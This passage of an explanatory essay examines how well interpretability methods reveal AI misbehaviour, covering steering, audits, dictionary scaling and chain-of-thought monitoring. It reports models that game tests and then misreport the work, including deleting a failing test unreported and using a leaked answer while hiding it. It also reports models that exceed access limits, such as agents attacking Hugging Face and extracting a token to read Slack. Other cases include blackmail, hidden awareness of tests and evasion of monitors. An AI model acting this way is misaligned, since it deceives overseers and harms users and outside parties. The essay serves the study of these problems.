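| Subtract "calm" | 66% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |

The same vectors affected cheating on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they added it, at up to twice the strength in the table. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so the activations contained information about the cause of the behaviour that a reader of the transcript would have missed.

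But adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, while adding more reduced it again. When Sofroniew and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the rate fell because a very angry model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat, which was also harmful. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate could have mistaken either intervention for a safety improvement.

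In Claude Mythos Preview, calmness had the opposite effect on a different kind of misconduct. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an early version had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't mentioned. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and let the model continue. Adding vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive steps more common, and adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made them less common. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive steps than before harmless ones.

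This is probably because the positive vectors made the model less likely to stop and think, and thinking tended to make the risks more prominent. In the blackmail scenario, the danger seems to have come from frantic reasoning, which calmness reduced. The experiments differ in the model, the behaviour and the exact vectors, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a developer can't assume that a vector that reduces one kind of misconduct makes models safer in general.

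Even for one model, a finding about a feature may not hold after further training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. The researchers saw no clear relation between a feature's effect in steering experiments and how much its activity changed. They sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from a bad behaviour and finding examples that had reinforced it.

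### Removing the idea of a test

The final version of Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. In 71% of the runs, it wrote that the situation was a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on this question that used the Jacobian lens. The researchers chose words such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark" that had appeared in the lens readouts for these six prompts, removed the matching directions from the activations, and ran the scenario again. The model now said it was in a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

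Nanda's objection to experiments with long responses applies here. The model may behave differently only because it can no longer write "this is a test". If so, banning those words from the output would have a similar effect, and the higher blackmail rate wouldn't show that an unspoken belief about the test had kept the rate low.

Nanda still expects that unspoken recognition played some part, because the unmodified model didn't blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test. If each of those roughly 52 runs had had a 7% chance of blackmail, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. This calculation is only suggestive, because it assumes the runs were independent and otherwise comparable. A direct test would ban mentions of a test from the output while leaving the activations alone, and compare the two blackmail rates.

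The 7% is also not the rate to expect when the model faces a real threat, because the intervention may have left some recognition of the test in place or disturbed other reasoning that uses the same directions. In most of the modified runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds, for example that blackmail is wrong whatever situation the model is in. Gurnee and colleagues therefore conclude that recognising the test was one of the causes of the good behaviour.

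A broader experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview gave a similar result. Anthropic built vectors from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent knew it was being tested, whether someone was monitoring it, or whether it behaved differently when watched. Suppressing these vectors during automated safety tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse. The effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had weaker or statistically insignificant effects. This control makes it unlikely that steering in an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect, but it doesn't resolve Nanda's objection, because the model also wrote less about being tested.

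### Backup pathways

A feature can matter even when intervening on it has no effect, because the model may have another way to produce the same result. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score for "Paris", and a second head adds 3 only when the first has not. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 3, because the other head adds 3. Removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither contributed to the answer.

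In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copied the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. The researchers called these backup heads. Because backup heads can compensate, a part of the model can look unimportant when disabled even if the model normally relies on it heavily.

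Backups might explain an unexpected result in the harm-pressure study. If attention falls because a harm-detection feature interacts with a refusal feature, removing either one should restore it. Goel and colleagues found that weakening the harm-detection feature on the right answer did not reliably do so. The feature could still affect the model's choice, since strengthening it on the wrong answer, which made the model represent that answer as more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%.

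The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm with several features spread over many layers, so suppressing one would leave the others in place. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not worked out. Deleting the features associated with a dangerous ability might therefore seem to remove it on test prompts, while other prompts still trigger it through other parts of the model.

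### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a bad feature is weaker evidence than finding one. Sparse autoencoders miss many concepts, and habits a model has practised often enough may never pass through the J-space. The strength of a clean result depends on how often the method misses a real problem. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and a method detects 60% of hidden aims with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, the method finds 60 of the 100 with a hidden aim. The other 40 are among the 940 that pass, so a model that passes still has a 4.3% chance of having one. With a detection rate of 10%, that chance would be 9.1%, only slightly lower than the 10% before testing.

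Nobody knows the detection rate for aims that arise by accident, because researchers can measure it only on aims they already know about. But there is direct evidence that current methods miss things. In another session, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its changes broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't report this. On about 10% of the tokens, text explanations of the activations referred to how a grader would judge the task, but Anthropic's researchers found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader and suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned one. Verbalizers can invent details, but a theme that recurs over so many tokens is fairly good evidence.

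Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but one of its searches was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It used the leaked answer and widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic's researchers thought the search was accidental because no worrying latents were active when the model wrote it. They may well be right, but their conclusion is less secure because the same SAE had no latent for awareness of a grader and may lack other relevant ones too.

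A search can also find nothing because it used the wrong prompts. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, using four versions saved at different stages of training. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens readouts of three versions and almost never in the unaffected baseline. On prompts unrelated to code, the lens showed no signal in any version.

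The strength of the signal also did not track how the model behaved. The signal was already substantial after the model had read invented documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. Later safety training weakened the signal and made the model behave well in chat, but the model remained misaligned on longer coding tasks. The words could therefore show that a model had absorbed certain ideas about itself, but not whether it would act on them.

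### Comparison with prompting and testing

Since features are imperfect guides to behaviour, how much do they add to methods that don't look inside the model? *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test, a game in which four teams investigated the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to hide this aim. The teams did not know the aim or how Anthropic had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not discover it.

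The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit revealing behavior from the model. The result is good evidence that auditors benefit from more access than conversation alone. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability itself helps, because every team that could examine the model's activations could also read its training data. In later automated audits of this model, agents that searched the pretraining data did just as well without natural language autoencoders as with them.

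Simple methods have an even clearer advantage for controlling a model than for investigating it. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. A language model judges whether each answer includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, and steering with SAE latents was not competitive. AxBench also tests methods for detecting a concept in a model's activations. One of the best simply subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This is in line with DeepMind's finding that an ordinary probe detected harmful requests better than SAE latents did.

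AxBench fairly tests whether steering is a practical way to get a model to write about something. SAEs may have done poorly partly because their latents were chosen by label, which the two green features show is unreliable. Prompting also can't replace steering as an experiment. Steering showed that Sonnet 4.5 may cheat more while its writing stays composed. A prompt asking it to act desperate couldn't have shown this, because it would probably have changed the model's text as well as its choices.

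## What happens to interpretability as models grow

Most of these studies examined one or two models, so they don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, conjectured that interpretability falls as models grow beyond the very simplest, then rises, and eventually falls again. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published the conjecture that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

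A linear regression is easy to understand because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Slightly stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts should become crisper and more like human ones. Beyond that point, the concepts would stay crisp but become alien and hard for people to recognise. Hubinger thought this final drop in interpretability might not happen if people had AI systems to help them interpret the models.

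The dip in the curve became known as the valley of confused abstractions. In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah said that the curve was a vague intuition from a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. It came from unsystematic observations of image models. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. AlexNet, a much larger image model, is clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah suggested that the stronger models might be clearer because they have better concepts, overfit less, or use less superposition.

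Neel Nanda doubts that the valley exists for language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Replying that today's large language models are still in the valley would make the curve compatible with almost any result, unless someone says in advance where the valley ends.

It also matters whether the curve shows the share or the number of a model's abilities that people understand. If researchers can explain nine of a small model's ten abilities and 200 of a large model's 1,000, the share falls from 90% to 20% while the number rises more than twentyfold. The share matters more to someone who wants assurance that a model has no dangerous habits.

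### Neurons in larger models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the rising part of the curve on 767 units from nine image models. A unit is roughly a neuron, or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. More than 1,900 participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more.

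With ordinary photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between models were small, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on the oldest, GoogLeNet. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to interpret. Training the same design on 400 million images instead of 1 million didn't make it easier to interpret overall, though in the models trained on more images, the later layers were easier to interpret than the earlier ones.

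GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the clearest model on Olah's list, so the study began about where the improvement he observed stopped. It found no further improvement. But its models had only 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and most of them differed in design as well as size. Cammarata's comparison varied only size and found readable neurons at every size.

The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images shown for each unit were the ones that activated it most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply.

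In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human participants. They scored each explanation of a neuron by how well GPT-4's guesses based on it correlated with the neuron's true activations. Researchers later applied this method to SAE latents.

OpenAI researchers generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's summary, slightly more than 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, say that scores "plummet" as the model being explained gets larger. Using a larger model to write the explanations improves scores, but only slowly.

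These scores also depend on which parts of the model are being explained. No short explanation can fit a polysemantic neuron. In one layer, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain, and the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This suggests that the low scores came largely from trying to explain individual neurons, although a search for explainable directions will find the easiest ones. Even the high scores may be too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that the most confident explanations had high error rates and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

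### Dictionaries for larger models

Sparse autoencoders don't assume that neurons are the right unit, but an autoencoder of a given size works less well on a larger model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4-like models of different sizes. With 32 latents active on each token, the autoencoders for larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

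In their formula for GPT-4, the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove shrinks slowly. With 32 active latents, it falls roughly as *n*^−0.16, where *n* is the number of latents in the dictionary, so halving it takes about 70 times as many. With 128 active, the exponent is −0.22, and halving it takes about 23 times as many.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and, if the cost per token is proportional to the number of latents, about 45 times as much compute. These estimates are too low for very large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens must eventually grow faster, because otherwise the amount of text per latent would keep shrinking towards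 zero.

Keeping the number of active latents fixed may put large models at a disadvantage, because they probably use more features at once. The results also measure reconstruction, and a dictionary that reconstructs activations poorly could still have latents that are easy to understand. But there are other reasons to expect larger models to be harder to interpret. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, notes that components in models above 70 billion parameters can combine in many more ways across layers. Each output may also depend on more attention heads, making it harder to tell which ones mattered.

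### Models built around named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that their models show the opposite trend and become easier to interpret as they grow. The researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that trains models to use named concepts so that no one has to find the concepts afterwards.

The first step was to label the training text. The researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to mark which concepts each passage contains. They then inserted a concept module between the transformer's last layer and its unembedding. The module rewrites the final vector as a sum:

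final vector = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known part adds up the directions of labelled concepts, each weighted by its strength. The discovered part does the same for about 100,000 other concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder is whatever the other two miss. Training penalises the model for misidentifying labelled concepts, for leaving too much to the remainder, and for storing the same information in the known and discovered parts.

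Since the unembedding is linear, each token's score splits exactly into three contributions. If "Paris" gets 3 points from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder, concepts account for 4.5 of its 5 points, or 90%. But this explains only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers still determine which concepts are active, so the module could show that the model relied on the concept of France without showing how it got there from champagne.

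The researchers trained models over a thousandfold range of compute, with and without the module. Some predicted the next token, while others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. In both kinds, four measures of interpretability improved with compute. The researchers fitted each measure with a scaling law, a formula that relates it to the compute *C* used in training:

measure = *e* ± *AC*^−β

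Here *e* is the limit that the measure approaches. For the share of the score that comes from concepts in diffusion models, *e* was 1 and β was 0.134, so ten times as much compute would close about a quarter of the remaining gap. A second formula treats the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D* separately:

measure = *e* ± (*A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β)

This fitted the data considerably better. Models became better at detecting concepts, and at keeping known concepts separate from discovered ones, mainly with more parameters. The match between concepts and their labels improved mainly with more text. In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to store concepts, while more text clarifies what each one means.

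The researchers then used both formulas to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens:

| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
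| Share of the score from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their labels (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that three predictions were close and that the overlap was lower than predicted. That is true of the simpler formula, but the overlap was about two and a half times what the better-fitting formula predicted. The share from concepts levels off at 1 in the simpler formula and at about 0.86 in the better-fitting one, so it is unclear whether the remainder would eventually disappear in larger models. The accurate prediction for detection is not very informative, because Guide Labs' chart already gives an error of 0.0023 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

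More training didn't always help. In the last third of Steerling's main training run, the overlap rose sharply, to about 2.7. The researchers blame their training schedule, which had caused no such problem in small trials. Steering also worked poorly on a late version of the model. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions, and asking for a concept in the prompt gave a better balance between including it and writing fluently than steering did. Steerling then went through another 150 billion tokens of training intended to fix these problems.

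### What the concepts cost

Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differed from it in design and training text, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept module alone. In the smaller models, adding the module changed the relationship between compute and prediction loss only slightly, and the researchers conclude that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale.

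That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the concept library was the same size for every model. The module therefore made up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million-parameter scale but only 4% in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes prediction loss appear to improve faster with scale. It may also exaggerate the gains in interpretability. Removing the remainder would force every prediction through concepts, but it hurt performance so much that the researchers kept it.

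The trend also may not hold for ordinary models. Training directly rewards progress on three of the four measures, so it isn't surprising that they improve with compute, as text prediction does. The fourth, the match with labels, is more interesting because training doesn't directly reward it. But ordinary training doesn't push a model to organise its final vector around 33,000 human labels. The share from concepts also includes discovered concepts, whose meaning no one has specified, so a model that used only those could score a perfect 1.

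Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it raised $9.3 million to bring interpretable models to market. Its study is still good evidence that developers can build some interpretability into larger models, and with much less overhead than weight-sparse training.

### Translations of more capable models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which allows a rare comparison between ordinary commercial models. The Opus NLA reconstructed activations least accurately throughout training, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that should have been in the activation.

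All three NLAs used the same training text and read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. But the researchers chose the settings and amount of training separately for each, so they describe the results as independent demonstrations rather than a controlled comparison of scale. The Opus NLA also has a more capable writer and reader, because both were made from copies of Opus. Opus itself may infer more from the same text, which would leave more for its NLA to describe.

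The lower reconstruction score is just as hard to interpret. Opus's activations may contain more that a short text can't convey, or its NLA may have needed more training. The J-lens results give a similar hint, as concept swaps worked more often on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on Haiku 4.5. Methods that rely on a model's command of language may work better as that command improves, but a handful of models from one company isn't enough evidence to establish this.

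### Whether large models converge

If large models came to represent the world in the same way, researchers could reuse much of what they learned about one model on the next. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens, even between models that process images and models that process text, and called it the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that models with more similar representations tend to perform better, but that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

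Researchers compare two models' activations through the relations between inputs, because the activations may not even have the same length and so can't be compared number by number. For example, they might give 1,000 photographs to an image model and the matching captions to a language model, find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and count how many neighbours the models have in common. Other measures compare the arrangement of all 1,000 items.

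Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a model wider or deeper can by itself raise such scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and measured the scores that arose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The models still increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

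Agreement on neighbours also falls when researchers use more items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a dog might be dogs of any kind. Among a million, they might all show the same breed in the same pose, and two models could easily disagree about such fine distinctions.

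There is some evidence that models converge, but it doesn't show that an explanation of one model will work on another. Two models could both place France closer to Italy than to chess, yet store these concepts along different directions and use them in different circuits. Models could also converge on concepts that people don't share, which would fit the last part of Olah's curve.

### Reading a trillion parameters

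Larger models take more resources to study. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Training a useful SAE may require only tens of millions of tokens for a small model, but according to *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, it required billions for Kimi. Goodfire used 3 billion for a first attempt.

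The main difficulty was saving the activations without slowing the model down. Fast software for running large models mixes text from different documents and splits long documents into pieces, so the engineers also had to keep track of which token each activation came from. They ran the model only on existing text, because it can process many tokens of existing text at once but generates new tokens one at a time.

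A group of eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. With ten groups, the job took six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. At 100 tokens per second, it would have taken nearly a year. The compressed activations from one layer filled about 33 terabytes, so 60 layers would take about 2,000 terabytes. Collecting 40 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, would take the same machines about 80 hours and require about 440 terabytes of storage per layer.

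Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model as it wrote out its reasoning. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the company's earlier SAEs, which were trained on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. A well-funded company can therefore run the method on very large models, but successful steering doesn't show how much of the model an SAE captures.

Human labour is a tighter limit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary would cost almost $60 million. Language models now do most of this work, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

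OpenAI argued in 2023 that this kind of automation would keep pace with AI development, because better models would write better explanations. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's then, and the procedure took a lot of compute. Automated labels also need causal tests, as the two features for green showed. Hubinger hoped that AI help could keep interpretability from declining once models pass the human level, but explanations would be harder to check there, because people would have to rely on explanations of concepts they couldn't recognise themselves.

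## What greater capability changes besides size

Even at the same size, a more capable model may do more work between one written token and the next, act over longer periods, or rely on concepts that people don't have. Each of these would make the model harder to understand. But it can also do more of the interpretability work itself.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, because it can read each one back in and start again from the first layer. People can read these results too, such as the 21 and the 42 in the working for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave only the answer to this problem, researchers needed the Jacobian lens to find those two numbers.

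Training can teach a model to do more with the same layers. For example, adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left, takes three rounds. A model that learns the second method can do longer sums before it has to write out intermediate results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large increase in what a model can do without written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these required an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't do its working in the answer or while using tools. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may be about ten times that of earlier models. (A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half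 the time.)

OpenAI also measured how much a reader can learn from Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A second model, called the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor's score is the share of cases with the behavior that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

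Monitors given only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tasks but remained on others. In one set of health questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion.

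Monitors given only actions and final answers scored higher on Astra than on Sol. Part of this gain was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But monitors given everything generally scored lower on Astra.

In a related test, OpenAI asked models to control how they wrote their reasoning, such as by using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it had to answer, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. However, the question required only recall. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task depends on, though Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to.

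OpenAI hasn't established why this control increased. It grew during reinforcement learning, when a model's size normally stays the same, and it correlated with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Optimising a model against a readout can make the readout less reliable, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. If so, written reasoning can become less informative as a side effect of training a model to be more capable.

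OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought, and the company is investigating activation monitoring. The argument for looking inside is strong, because steps that a model doesn't write down leave traces only in its activations. But although the results show that the chain of thought is becoming worse evidence, they don't show that activations are good enough evidence to rely on instead. The Jacobian lens can miss a step that no single token describes, and a verbalizer can describe one that never happened. OpenAI's tests would be a good way to compare the two kinds of evidence, because the researchers could give an activation-based monitor the same questions and check its responses against answers they already have.

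### Silent awareness of tests

Models sometimes reason about being tested without writing it down. A newsletter post by akulakov reports that activation verbalizers found unspoken awareness of being evaluated in about 29% of test sessions with Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, about 24% of Claude Fable 5's training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited it. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding caveats, rather than the code itself. In real use, the figure fell to about 3%.

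The later Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to recognise tests more often than its predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that internal readouts linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

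cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The concrete choice could be to refuse a harmful request or just to add a caveat. The 43% is therefore a reason to trust the audit less, but it doesn't tell a developer how differently the model would behave outside a test.

OpenAI tried to account for test awareness when it compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation fixed and had both models produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. Astra's actions received 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol's, but its chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model had written that it might be in a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags.

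This makes it unlikely that written awareness of being tested explains Astra's better behaviour. But the check can't rule out cases where Astra recognised a test without writing that it had. The results for the Claude models suggest that such cases may be common, although OpenAI's more realistic tasks may have produced fewer of them.

### Causes hundreds of steps back

Most interpretability methods explain one activation or one token at a time, so covering every token of a long transcript is already impractical. An agent may work for hours, using tools, writing files and exchanging messages with other agents.

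Even with more computing power, a single attribution graph couldn't trace an action back through text that another agent wrote. Suppose an agent writes in a notes file that a test requires administrator access, and 900 steps later another agent reads the note and searches for a password. An attribution graph for the search would trace it back only to the words of the note. To find out why the note was there, a researcher would have to identify the agent that wrote it and start again with that agent's activations.

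In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its August investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Explaining an event like this requires a record of which agents posted what and which acted on it. An agent's activations could help explain why it followed a message, but not how the message got there.

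Serious misconduct is also rare, so investigators first have to find it. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged for serious misalignment 34 times, or in about one in 1,600 tasks. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Someone who chose a few dozen sessions at random for close study would probably see nothing like this.

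Once investigators know where to look, a model's internals can provide evidence that its written reasoning doesn't. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where the model wrote cleanup code. Its written reasoning didn't mention rules, deception or strategy, but features for concealment were active as it wrote the code, and another interpretability tool described the purpose as "avoiding detection".

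Programmers often remove temporary files for innocent reasons, so the written reasoning alone did not suggest concealment, but the internal evidence did. The agreement between the two tools makes this explanation more plausible but does not prove it. Both tools may have responded to the same ambiguous signal, and features for evasion can be active even when a model represents a workaround as legitimate. A stronger test would suppress the concealment features and check whether the model still wrote the cleanup code.

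Even when a model writes a lot, the causes of its actions can remain unclear. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions.

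Researchers could weaken the model's representation of being in a simulation and repeat the exercise. But in a long run, an intervention that changes an early message or command also changes what the agent sees afterwards. To learn whether the representation affects a particular decision, they would have to intervene just before that decision and keep the earlier history fixed, as OpenAI did in its behavioural comparison.

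### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

Even a perfect record of a model's internal steps would be of limited use if no one could recognise the concepts involved. Chris Olah's curve predicts such concepts in models that exceed human ability. Chess is a good place to look for them because computers have long played it better than people and it is fairly easy to check whether a move is good.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The researchers started from positions where an earlier and a later version of the system preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

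In each position, they compared the sequence of moves that the search chose with sequences it rejected. They then looked for a vector *v*, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that met this condition at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activation after *t* moves of the chosen sequence, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one. The vector therefore represents something the chosen sequence has more of, such as active pieces. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

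Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. If the vector captured a useful concept, this training should help more than training on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

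A second filter kept only the concepts that were easier to express using activations from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

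| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become used to AlphaZero's style without learning the particular concepts. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero controlled for the second possibility by comparing concept positions with random ones. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have made the result much stronger.

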